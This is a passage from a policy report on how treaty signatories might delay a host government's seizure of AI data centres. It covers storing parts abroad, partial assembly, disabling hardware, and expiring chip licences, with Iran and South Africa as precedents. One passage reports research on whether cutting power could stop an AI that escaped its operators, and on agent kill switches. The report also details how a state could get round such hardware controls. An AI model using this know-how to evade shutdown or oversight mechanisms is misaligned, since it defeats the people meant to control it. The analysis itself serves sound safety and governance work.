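Transformers have the longest lead times of any part in the building. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that over four years waits have grown from about six months to more than two years, and that large units need a type of steel that only one American mill produces. PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest units.

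Average waits are shorter. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear in the second quarter of 2025. The Next Web cites nearly the same transformer figure as current, so it may be repeating the older survey. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* is more optimistic. It puts waits above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest, with substantial new factory capacity due in 2026. Switchgear waits, however, may be getting longer. The Next Web reports that some suppliers have almost no capacity left to sell before 2029, and the American Public Power Association cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate of 18 to 36 months for critical data-centre components.

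None of this would delay a host government for long, because it could take a transformer from a steelworks or another substation on its own grid. Large units are usually custom-built and may not fit, but several smaller ones can share the load, and Power Magazine reports that smaller distribution transformers have become easier to get. Diesel generators could also power the first racks. The 72 GB200 racks that make up 12,900 H100-equivalents draw about 9 megawatts, which six or seven large generators could supply with some left for cooling. A host might have partial power in two to six weeks, compared with a lead time of two years or more.

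Transformers are also very difficult to move. One large enough for this site weighs around 100 tonnes, and a crew has to drain its oil before transporting it. Circuit breakers, the working parts of switchgear, are easier to move because many of them roll out for maintenance. But the breakers are common types, and a host could take replacements from other buildings within one to three weeks.

Power shelves, from companies such as Delta, Lite-On and Flex, are easy to carry and might take three to six months to order. They supply about 50 volts, close to what telephone exchanges use, so a host could adapt telecoms equipment instead in one to three weeks. Vertiv, Schneider Electric and others sell cooling cabinets containing pumps and heat exchangers, with a likely wait of three to nine months. Each cabinet can weigh a tonne or more, and a host could replace it in two to four weeks with pumps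 and heat exchangers from food and chemical plants.

### Making do with slower equipment

A host with its own electronics industry might connect the racks with whatever equipment it had and accept slower training, rather than try to replace the missing network. The slowdown depends on how much data the racks have to exchange and how long they compute between exchanges.

Take a model with 500 billion weights that learns from 60 million tokens (fragments of words) at each step. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a step, which the full site performs in 1.8 seconds. If every rack holds a complete copy of the model, each must also send about 2 terabytes of results to the others. Assuming that the racks can compute and send at the same time, a step lasts as long as the slower of the two activities. The estimated training speeds, compared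 with the original network, are:

| Network between racks | Speed per accelerator | Time to exchange results | Full site | 72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 gigabits a second | 0.6 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Older data-centre equipment | 100 gigabits a second | 2.2 seconds | 81% | 100% |
| Office-grade equipment | 10 gigabits a second | 22 seconds | 8% | 63% |

With older data-centre equipment, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the full site would take 14 days instead of 12. With office-grade equipment, it would take more than 140 days, well past a 90-day response. But researchers have published training methods in which groups of machines exchange results only occasionally. If the racks exchanged results every 50 steps, the full site would lose at most a fifth of its speed even on the slowest network, although the model might learn somewhat less from each operation. The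 smaller group of racks loses less speed because each rack does more computing between exchanges.

Missing switches inside the racks are a bigger problem. Without them, a GB200 accelerator can send data to its neighbours at about 50 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The host could split the model into 72 consecutive slices, one per accelerator, and pass each piece of text down the line. Accelerators then stand idle while the line fills and empties:

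*idle share = 71 / (71 + number of text sequences per line)*

With sequences of 4,096 tokens, each line in the full site handles about 27 sequences per step and is idle 72 per cent of the time. On 72 racks, each line handles about 200 and is idle 26 per cent of the time. Better scheduling would reduce the idle time in both cases. The host would first have to make the accelerators start without their switches. If it did so without improving the scheduling, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the full site would take about 41 days. Removing the switch trays would therefore add about a month of work time, even though the host could manage without replacing them. Removing them would also slow the running of large finished models, perhaps by half, but would not prevent it.

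The host loses very little performance by using ordinary power equipment. Telecoms converters might waste 5 or 10 per cent more electricity, so a given supply would run slightly fewer racks. The host can also tolerate weak cooling, because accelerators become more efficient at lower power. If it could remove only half the heat, it might still get about 70 per cent of the site's normal speed. The objection is therefore right about power and cooling and largely right about the network between racks, but it does not apply to the accelerators, because the host has no substitute for them.

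### Where to keep the parts

Storing components at a second site in the host state protects against someone who takes over a single building, such as a rogue company or a local authority, but not against a government that seizes every site on its soil at once. That government gets the parts on the first day and is delayed only by the time it takes to truck them back and refit them.

Storing the parts in another state puts them beyond the reach of the host's police. If the owner of American-owned clusters in Mongolia wants to deny them to the host, the obvious place to store the parts is the United States. A state that hosts its own clusters would have to send the parts to a rival or a third country, which may be hard to negotiate. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in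 the United States in May 2025, so for most of the world's capacity, a store that would withstand seizure by the host has to be outside the United States.

A foreign custodian could side with the host, or hold back parts during normal operation to win concessions on something else. It might also use the parts itself, so a country without compatible clusters is a safer choice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia, Italy and South Korea as American allies with no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips, though China would probably not consider any of them neutral.

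International custody means that a body such as the treaty's inspectorate holds the parts and decides when to release them. This reduces the risk that one government will withhold them for its own purposes, but it does not stop a seizure if the warehouse is in the host state, because the inspectorate's locks and seals would not keep out soldiers. An internationally run store in a third country is the best of these arrangements, because the host would have to win over or coerce both the inspectorate and the country where the store is. Storing switch trays in one such country and transceivers in another would give some protection if either country changed sides.

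### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran's nuclear programme is a real-world test of international monitoring of parts that stay on the host's soil. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and they work in linked groups called cascades, much as accelerators work in clusters. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, under the nuclear deal of July 2015 before the deal took effect on 16 January 2016. Iran stored the surplus at Natanz, its main enrichment site, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it continuously. The surplus included 1,008 advanced IR-2m centrifuges.

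The time gained by storing the centrifuges depended on how quickly Iran could reinstall them. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, calculate that in January 2016 Iran would have needed 12.4 months to make enough material for a bomb if it reinstalled only its older centrifuges. This is close to the American government's estimate of 12 months at the time. If Iran also reinstalled its IR-2m centrifuges, which Albright and Burkhard assume would take three months, the time would have fallen to seven or eight months.

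Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and soon reinstalled one IR-2m cascade in a pilot plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes the later installations in the main plant at Natanz. Iran had installed one cascade there by October 2020, and in December it announced three more, of 174 machines each. Two of these were complete by 21 February 2021, and one had been enriching uranium since 30 January. Iran had announced another two cascades by then. *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021) reports that Iran was using 696 of the machines on 1 April and had all six cascades, with up to 1,044 machines, in place by 21 April.

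Five cascades thus took between four and five months from the December announcement, a little longer than the three months that Albright and Burkhard assumed for six. But Iran was breaking the deal step by step, and an explosion damaged the plant in April, so a determined effort might have been faster. Some of the machines may also have been new, though the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* calls the IR-2m deployment a "build-back", which suggests that most came out of storage. The survey also notes that advanced centrifuges could use the existing pipework.

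The monitoring let inspectors report each new cascade within weeks, but it could not keep the machines in storage once Iran had decided to use them.

The store also gave Iran a supply of spares. In the three months or so to February 2021, Iran withdrew 97 older centrifuges to replace failed ones, as the deal allowed. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* finds that neither normal failures nor the April sabotage seemed to have substantially reduced the total number of these older machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) finds that the damaged cascades had almost fully recovered by November. Spare compute trays in the host country could similarly help the host recover from a strike on a seized cluster.

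The institute concluded in its survey that a renewed deal would restore a 12-month margin only if the advanced centrifuges were destroyed, and that storing them would leave only five or six months. The parties never restored the deal, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. America's intelligence chief testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

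### South Africa's divided weapons

South Africa separated the parts of its nuclear weapons for a different reason, to prevent its own people from using one without permission. By 1989 it had built six devices, five of them deliverable, and had made the uranium parts for a seventh. Each worked by firing one piece of uranium into another, and neither half could explode alone. According to SIPRI (2020), a Swedish research institute, staff kept the front and back halves in separate vaults. Each vault took two people to open, a different pair for each, and only one half could normally be out at a time. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a stricter rule, that both halves could leave storage together only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code.

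These controls made it very hard for a few insiders to assemble a bomb, and neither account reports an unauthorised use. They were never meant to stop the government, which controlled every vault and could have had a weapon assembled within hours. The programme ended because, in February 1990, President de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled. Dismantling began that July, and by 6 September 1991 the staff had melted down all the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation.

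How long dividing a machine delays a seizure therefore depends on who controls the separate parts. South Africa's vaults resemble a cluster whose owner keeps the switch trays in another locked room. That arrangement would stop a dishonest technician but not the host country's army. Stocks kept outside the vaults can also weaken such a system. SIPRI finds it unclear how well South Africa protected the uranium that must have accumulated between 1982 and 1988, when it completed no weapons. Unused trays and spare modules could leave a similar gap at an AI site.

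### The parts compared

The delay needed at the example site was 43 to 55 days for a training run, and 70 days if the host already had a capable model to run. Storing compute trays abroad is the only option in the table that clearly meets either figure. Removing switch trays from the racks can help meet the 43 to 55 days by slowing the training itself. The lead times for transformers and switchgear come from the industry sources above, and all other times are estimates for a competent host that can requisition equipment.

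| Part | Ordinary lead time, 2026 | Host's fastest way round | Moving and handling | Worth storing apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays with accelerators | 6–12 months | over a year without foreign help | 30 kg each; drain first | Yes, for reserve hardware |
| Standard host memory | 3–9 months | 2–3 weeks, from other servers | very easy | No |
| Vera Rubin memory modules | 3–9 months | 6–10 weeks, by copying them | very easy, but easy to stockpile | Yes, for reserve hardware, as a second measure |
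| Storage drives | 3–9 months | days | very easy | Only to remove data and software |
| Switch trays inside racks | 6–12 months | 3–6 weeks, with training 26–72% slower | easy | Yes, if the site can do without them |
| Cable cartridges | 3–9 months | same as switch trays | bulky and delicate | No |
| Optical transceivers | 3–9 months | 2–6 weeks, with slower equipment | easy; keep clean | Yes, at sites that mainly run models |
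| Power shelves | 3–6 months | 1–3 weeks, with telecoms equipment | easy | No |
| Transformers | 1–5 years | 2–6 weeks, from the grid or with generators | about 100 tonnes | No |
| Switchgear | 10 months to 3 years | 1–3 weeks, from other buildings | breakers roll out | No |
| Cooling units | 3–9 months | 2–4 weeks, with industrial pumps | a tonne or more | No |

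## Keeping a cluster partly unassembled

Partial assembly means keeping the parts of a cluster on site but not fully installed, connected or commissioned. Commissioning is the work of starting, testing and repairing a new system until it runs reliably. A host that seizes a partly assembled cluster has every part from the first day, so only the remaining work delays it. Much of that work falls in the integration and testing stage, where each extra day adds a full day to the delay.

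### From crates to a working cluster

Racks usually leave the factory with their trays installed. A GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a crew needs a strong floor and lifting equipment to move it into place. Electricians then connect the power while pipefitters attach the coolant hoses, fill the loop, remove trapped air and check for leaks. For the similar GB300 rack, Lenovo lists kits for pumping in coolant, nitrogen fittings for draining a tray and ordinary hand tools such as a torque screwdriver. A competent industrial contractor could supply the tools and the people.

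Network cabling takes more labour. The American AI company Imbue set up a cluster of 4,088 H100s with more than 12,000 connections (*From bare metal to a 70B model*). At the same ratio, the 40,000 accelerators at the example 100-megawatt site would need about 120,000 connections. If each took six minutes, a hundred people working ten-hour days would finish in 12 days.

Engineers next install the management software, switch on the racks and update the firmware, the low-level software stored in each device. Nvidia's installation guide follows roughly this order and ends with a long series of validation checks. At Imbue, about 10 per cent of the machines failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as broken power supplies and wrongly connected cables. Others started but could not run their accelerators properly, and staff had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of the servers.

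The machines then go through burn-in, heavy use that exposes weak parts. A guide from the hardware vendor RDP recommends at least 72 hours, or five to seven days for large or liquid-cooled systems, with no errors in the last 48 hours. Early faults can be common. Engineers on one cluster of several thousand accelerators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by fixing recurring problems, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). If those rates applied to the 9,900 compute trays at the example site, about 200 would fail each day at first and about ten later. A single failed machine can interrupt an entire training job, according to *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced accelerators.

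Getting the network between racks to work is probably the hardest stage. Imbue found that its contractors had followed a faulty design and built eight separate networks instead of one. After the rewiring, many links still failed intermittently, but only under load. The engineers eventually sent as much data as possible through every port at once and disabled the ports that failed. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) also describes the network as perhaps the most challenging part to get running quickly, because a large site has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and dust can spoil their connectors.

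A host can speed up most of the physical work by hiring more people, since crews can place, connect and test many racks at the same time. Tuning the network is harder to speed up, because engineers have to test it as a whole and few people have done this at scale. Manufacturers often help. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes hardware vendors as "indispensable" while the team fixed loose cables and wrongly ordered machines. A government that had just broken a treaty might not get that help, though it could try to recruit engineers with the same experience.

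However, the host does not have to fix everything. Imbue used its healthy machines while the others awaited repair. If 10 per cent of the example site never worked, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 13 days instead of 12. Even mature clusters have frequent faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on 32,000 accelerators that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers but made progress 95 to 97 per cent of the time.

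### How long real installations take

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that it took 122 days from start to finish. Nvidia (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, gives the same figure for the building and computer together, and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* rightly warns against treating the 19 days as the length of the whole project, but 19 days is the more relevant figure for a host that already has the building.

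That installation time may still be too short for the full cluster. Musk announced the start of training in July 2024 (in a post reproduced in Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs*, 2024), but did not announce that the 100,000-chip cluster was online until September. If the last accelerators joined then, installation took about 60 days, and 40,000 accelerators would take 24 days at that rate. If all 100,000 were ready when training began, 40,000 would take eight days.

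The 122 days included less construction than one might assume, because xAI took over a dormant industrial building, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) instead describes the cluster as built from scratch. The Carnegie Endowment considers the project unrepresentative because xAI used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. xAI then doubled the cluster in roughly 92 more days by repeating a standard arrangement of racks, cooling units and network equipment.

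Most published figures for 2025 and 2026 measure construction time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through permits and satellite images, found that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity. The one-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. The Carnegie Endowment calculates from Epoch's data that American sites take an average of 13 months to begin operating with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. A host that seizes a finished site avoids nearly all of this work.

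Two other figures are closer to what the host would face. Epoch AI uses a working assumption of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, including fitting out the interior. Khashab and colleagues define "Time-to-AI" as the period from installing the accelerators to running a full-scale training job. They say AI sites now reach capacity more than ten times faster than conventional data centres, which take one to two years. But their own example, Colossus, took four months, which is only three to six times faster.

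A new type of rack can take longer to get working the first time. In June 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was the first cloud provider to bring up and validate a Vera Rubin rack, after what Nvidia describes as months of joint engineering. CoreWeave's Harshdeep Banwait told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the hardest part was getting all the components to work together. A host that seized racks of a new design might have similar trouble, but once those racks had been in reserve for a year or two, many engineers elsewhere would know how to install them.

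Principled Technologies' *The science behind the report* (2026) describes a timed test from March 2026 in which engineers at a testing company set up two eight-chip servers and their supporting equipment. The work took 53 hours, of which racking and cabling took only three. Research and planning took more than 21 hours, and most of the rest went on software, testing and correcting mistakes. A Dell technician with a factory-assembled rack needed just over eight hours in total. The result suggests that planning, software and testing can take a crew much longer than physical assembly, although Dell paid for the test and cabling is a far larger share of the work in a large cluster.

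### Three levels of partial assembly

An owner could stop the work at any of three points:

- **Crated:** the racks are on site in their shipping crates.
- **Racked but uncabled:** the racks are in place and attached to power and pipework, but have no coolant or network cables.
- **Cabled but uncommissioned:** everything is connected, but nobody has filled the cooling loops, updated the firmware or tested the system.

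The estimates below start from the 35-day restart of the example site. For a new cluster, they include 28 days for integration and testing instead of 14: a week for coolant and firmware, a week for burn-in and two weeks for repairs and network tuning. New cabling adds a week for finding mistakes. A crew that places 35 racks a day takes 16 days to place all 550, and cabling then takes 14 days. For crated racks, the last stage is five days shorter because the host can test the first racks while it installs the others.

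| State at seizure | Longest task | Integration and testing | Restart time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 21 days (software and staff) | 14 days | 35 days | none |
| Cabled but uncommissioned | 21 days (software and staff) | 28 days | 49 days | 14 days |
| Racked but uncabled | 21 days (software and staff) | 35 days | 56 days | 21 days |
| Crated | 30 days (placing and cabling) | 30 days | 60 days | 25 days |

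Crating the racks delays the host only four days longer than leaving them uncabled, because the host can do much of the heavy work while it waits for software and engineers. Leaving the racks in place without network cables therefore looks better. It also spares the owner from moving hundreds of heavy racks and lets staff test a few of them occasionally.

If the response takes 90 days, the restart has to take at least 78, so none of the three levels is sufficient alone. If a host had software and engineers ready on the first day and worked twice as quickly, it could restart the crated cluster in 30 days and the uncabled one in about 25.

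Combining partial assembly with separated storage adds little delay beyond separated storage alone, because the host can assemble racks while waiting for the missing parts. If the network switches are missing and take 45 days to replace, the host can install and test individual racks in that time, leaving perhaps 21 days of network testing after the switches arrive. The restart would then take 66 days, compared with 59 for a cluster that was already running and is missing only its switches.

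A host in a hurry can also concentrate its workers on a few racks. Imbue trained on 100 to 200 machines while much of its network was still unreliable. Those machines hold 800 to 1,600 H100s, enough to pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in one to two weeks. Running a finished model takes even fewer machines, and the delay needed in that case is 70 days. Crating every rack might delay the first half-dozen by only five days.

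Once a cluster has been commissioned, its owner has replaced the weak parts and corrected the wiring, and unplugging the cables does not bring those faults back. A reserve made from retired equipment would therefore restart sooner than one made from new equipment. The owner could restore some of the delay by keeping the wiring plan abroad and removing the labels, although the host could work out much of the plan by tracing the connections.

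### Why newer racks weaken the measure

Older compute trays contain many cables and hoses that someone has to fit by hand. A GB300 tray takes about 100 minutes to assemble, according to StorageReview. The Vera Rubin tray uses circuit boards and plug-in connectors instead, and its only external connections are two coolant hoses. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports Nvidia's claim that this makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster, which would cut the assembly time to between five and six minutes.

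In July 2026 Nvidia also said that assembly time had fallen "from hours to one minute", though on another page it claims only a threefold improvement in servicing. Wccftech reports that installation now takes two hours instead of two days. These figures apparently refer to different tasks, and none is for a complete cluster.

If a site kept 9,900 trays in pieces, assembling them at 100 minutes each would take 16,500 hours of work, or about eight days with a hundred technicians on duty for 20 hours a day. Trays for the newer rack take one-eighteenth of the time, so the same crew would finish in less than half a day. An owner who relied on dismantled trays would therefore lose nearly all the delay by upgrading.

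Network assembly is changing more slowly. Dell now sells factory-built network racks and claims that they save days or weeks of wiring on site. Nvidia has begun to build the optical parts into some of its switches, which leaves fewer separate transceivers for an owner to remove. In a later rack design called Kyber, processor boards will plug into a central panel that connects them, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. Workers must still run the long cables between racks, and faster tray assembly does not shorten burn-in. But fewer internal cables should mean fewer early faults. If that saved one of the two weeks allowed for repairs and network tuning, the delay from leaving a cluster uncommissioned would fall from 14 days to seven.

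The newer racks also tolerate missing parts better. Nvidia says that a Vera Rubin rack can keep operating while technicians remove switch trays, or with only some of them installed. An owner who wants to disable a rack by storing its switch trays elsewhere would therefore have to find out how many to remove, because half might not be enough.

### Running part of a site

An unassembled cluster can't run anything, so partial assembly is unsuitable for machines that customers use every day. Dismantling a cluster after each approved training run would also be impractical, because the owner would spend weeks recommissioning it for the next one. Like separated storage, the measure suits hardware that would be idle anyway, such as reserves, switched-off chips and replacements that arrive early, although the owner has still paid for equipment that earns nothing.

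A site can run some of its racks and keep the others separate, in reserve. The simplest arrangement is to put the reserve racks in their own hall, with a separate power supply, cooling loop and network. Running and reserve racks can also share a cooling loop if each rack has its own valves. CoreWeave has developed a valve assembly that monitors for leaks and lets staff drain one Vera Rubin rack while neighbouring racks keep running.

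The working part has to be small enough that the host cannot finish a prohibited run with it. If an ordinary restart takes 35 days, the host has 55 days to train before a response on day 90. About 21,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time, so the owner would have to run fewer than 117 of the 550 racks, about a fifth of the site. This works only if the reserve stays out of use for all 90 days. If the reserve were only crated, the host could have it running on day 60 and finish the training around day 66, so the owner would also need to keep the reserve's compute trays abroad. This would still not prevent a small run, because the working racks alone would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations within a day of restarting.

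The working racks also make the reserve easier to start, because they give the host tested software, a source of spare parts and local staff who know the equipment. With that help, a crated reserve might take closer to 30 days to start than 60. The owner could reduce this advantage by using a different generation of rack for the reserve, so that fewer parts are interchangeable, and by bringing in foreign crews to maintain it.

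### Damage, leaks and practice

A crew may break something every time it moves or opens a machine. Imbue thought that the fragile cables inside its machines came loose whenever anyone worked on the accelerators. Designs without those cables should be damaged less often, but dust can still get into optical connectors and a hard knock can damage a cold plate. Caps on the connectors, clean storage and shock sensors on the crates would reduce the risk.

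RDP warns that faulty coolant fittings typically start leaking only after hours at operating temperature and several cycles of heating and cooling. A rack that passes a cold pressure test can therefore leak onto its electronics a few days later. Owners should drain and refill racks no more often than necessary, since a fitting could fail each time.

There is little published evidence on how AI racks age in storage. Ordinary experience with electronics suggests that seals harden, leftover coolant corrodes metal, the small batteries on circuit boards run down, and unpowered drives can lose data. Dry air and nitrogen-filled cold plates would probably slow some of this. Starting a tenth of the racks each year would give the owner some warning of wider problems, but the owner would have to commission those racks.

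A rack stored in a crate for a year will also have older firmware than the racks around it, and Imbue found that upgrading only half of its cluster could disrupt management of the entire network. Old firmware can also contain serious faults. In the 32,000-accelerator run, a firmware bug caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data. An owner should keep a complete, tested set of firmware for the reserve, preferably outside the host state.

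Such faults should not count as part of the delay, because they are unpredictable and hurt the owner's legitimate use of the reserve as much as they hurt a thief. The host can also discard the worst machines. With a fifth of the site out of action, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 15 days instead of 12.

Practice is harder to guard against than damage, because the owner's staff need it. The engineers in the Dell test could skip most of their 21 hours of research and planning on a second installation. xAI added its second 100,000 accelerators in about three-quarters of the time the first took, although the first period included converting the building. Local technicians who install new racks every few months could become just as quick, and timed reassembly exercises would train them further. The owner should estimate the delay for the fastest crew the host could plausibly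 hire, and revise the estimate whenever the racks or the people change.

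## Disabling hardware in place so that it can be restored

Disablement means making hardware unusable in a way its rightful operator can reverse. Unlike separated storage and partial assembly, it suits a cluster that customers use every day, because the machines run normally until someone suspects a seizure. The owner can then cut the power, lock or remove the control equipment, erase the firmware and keys that the machines need to start, or stop renewing a permission that the chips need to keep running. These measures are in rough order of added delay, from shortest to longest. The estimates below again use the example 100-megawatt site, where an ordinary restart takes 35 days (21 for software and staff, then 14 for integration and testing).

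### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law, and calls disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". One reason is backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

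Backup generators can run for as long as someone delivers fuel. If the whole example site ran on diesel, it would burn about 620,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker loads. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 12 days and use about 250 loads, which is expensive but within reach of most governments. The 72 racks that could finish the same run in 90 days would need only two or three loads a day, including fuel for cooling. These figures assume that generators burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour and are large enough for the load, which is not true at every site.

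Colgan and colleagues consider a government acting against a runaway system on its own territory. In a seizure, the opponent is the host government, which has authority over the grid operator, the utility and the police at the gate. If the owner's engineers trip the breakers from abroad, local electricians can close them by hand within hours. A neighbouring country that supplies the host's electricity could stop exporting it, but the host could still give the site priority over other users. In either case, restoring power takes less than the 21 days needed for software and staff, so a power cut adds nothing to the restart time.

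Cutting the power is slightly more useful when a government takes over a running site with the operators still on shift, because it stops the job in progress and loses the work done since the last saved copy, perhaps an hour's worth.

The MIRI draft instead makes switching chips off a routine measure. If the treaty's inspectorate decides it cannot verify what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved instruments must continually confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues expect that many chips may have to remain off until monitoring technology matures. The rule works while inspectors are present, but a host that has expelled them can switch the chips back on.

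### Locking or removing control equipment

Each compute tray contains a management controller, a small separate computer that switches the tray on, monitors its temperature and loads its firmware. Management servers send commands to these controllers and install the software for each job. Other controllers, similar to those used in factories, operate the pumps, valves and breakers.

An owner can lock all of this from abroad in minutes by cancelling passwords and access credentials. Some commercial products already do this to stop AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that blocks every credential an agent needs. Unlike an agent, a host's technicians can open a server and reset it, or replace the management servers, which are ordinary computers. Either would probably take one or two weeks, and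 the host has to replace the control software anyway.

Removing the controllers would delay a host for longer. A host could run the pumps by hand or fit industrial controllers in one to three weeks. In some trays the management controller sits on a small plug-in card, and finding or adapting thousands of replacements might take two to four weeks. At the upper end, that would move the restart from day 35 to day 42. The owner could refit the cards in all 9,900 trays in three to four days, with fifty technicians working ten-hour days and spending ten minutes on each tray. But someone has to remove the cards first and get them out of the country, which is hard once soldiers have arrived.

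### Erasing firmware and keys

A cryptographic key is a secret number that unlocks encrypted data or proves a device's identity. Erasing one takes a fraction of a second and makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. This protects the model weights and control software on the site's drives very well, but it does little to protect the hardware, because the host can wipe the drives and install its own programs.

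Erasing the firmware stops a machine from starting only until the host installs a new copy. The host cannot write its own firmware, because a small permanent program inside a modern accelerator checks at power-up that the firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature and loads nothing that fails the check. However, the same signed files work on every tray of the same model, so the host can copy them from spare trays, another data centre or a friendly customer abroad.

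Collecting a matching set of files for all the devices in a rack might take one or two weeks. If the site's roughly 15,000 compute and switch trays had to be reloaded by hand, at half an hour each, a hundred technicians would need about a week. Both tasks fit within the 21 days for software and staff. Mismatched versions might add a week to testing, which would move the restart to day 42. If nobody in the country had the right files and the host needed six weeks to get them, the restart would slip to day 63.

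The owner, who has a complete set, could reload most trays over the network in a day or two. Some would probably fail and need repair by hand.

Copied files would be useless if each chip also needed its own secret, stored abroad. This works only if the chip itself cannot run without the secret. Expiring permissions depend on the same kind of chip.

### Permissions that expire

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need an "operating license". The scheme relies on digital signatures. The licensing body has a private key that only it can use to sign a message, and every chip has a matching public key that can check the signature but cannot create one. In outline, a licence would work as follows:

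1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and secret key, and stores the licensing body's public key where nobody can change it.
2. Before its current licence runs out, the chip generates a random number and sends it out with its identity and a record of its use, signed with its own key.
3. The licensing body checks that the chip is on the register and that its site still complies with the agreement.
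4. If so, the body signs a new licence that contains the chip's identity, the random number and a limit on further use.
5. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the number. If all three are right, it resets its counter and carries on.
6. If no valid licence arrives, the chip works until the counter reaches zero and then refuses new jobs.

A host could not forge a licence without the private key. Another chip's licence would fail because the identity would be wrong, and replaying an old one would fail because the random number would have changed. Stopping renewal does not damage the hardware, and a new licence gets it working again within minutes.

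The unit in which the licence runs out matters a great deal. A calendar date sounds natural, but the chip would need a clock that the host could not stop or set back. Counting hours of use inside the chip is easier to protect. However, a chip that is switched off then keeps its remaining allowance. A host that needs 35 days to restart the cluster would still have all of that allowance when it finished. In the worst case, with the seizure just after every chip has renewed, the full site could perform:

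| Licence length, in hours of use | Operations before every chip stops |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 week | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A weekly licence would prevent a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but allow one well above the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. To keep the host below that limit, a licence would have to last less than about 2.8 hours. Hourly licences would be easy to issue, since renewing them for 40,000 accelerators would take about 11 messages a second, but a broken cable would then stop a legitimate cluster within an hour.

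Under Plan A, each power's chips would need permissions of this kind, called "continue" messages, from the other power. According to Forethought, a power that detected a violation would stop sending them.

The MIRI draft's list of possible verification methods includes "remote deactivation capabilities" with which the treaty's Executive Council could disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The clause does not specify whether the chips would run until ordered to stop or need repeated permission to continue. Requiring repeated permission is much better against a seizure, because a host can block a stop order by disconnecting the site from the internet. If the chips need permission to continue, disconnecting the site only ensures that their licences run out.

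### How ready the chips are

None of this is available in a form that would withstand a determined state. In September 2026 Axios reported that versions of the CNAS technology exist, but that CNAS thinks today's systems need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded chip-based controls "low" for readiness, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes. It graded data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, "high". That grade presumably assumes that the operator cooperates, so it is little evidence that the controls would work after a seizure.

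Scher and colleagues allow two to five years from late 2025 for developing good mechanisms, and think that fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years if the parties already knew where the chips were. That would put completion between late 2028 and late 2032. Replacing the chips instead of retrofitting them could take about four years. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten, but monitoring a chip is easier than locking it against its owner. In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo still listed retrofit kits that would restrict chips to running finished models among the things engineers needed to build.

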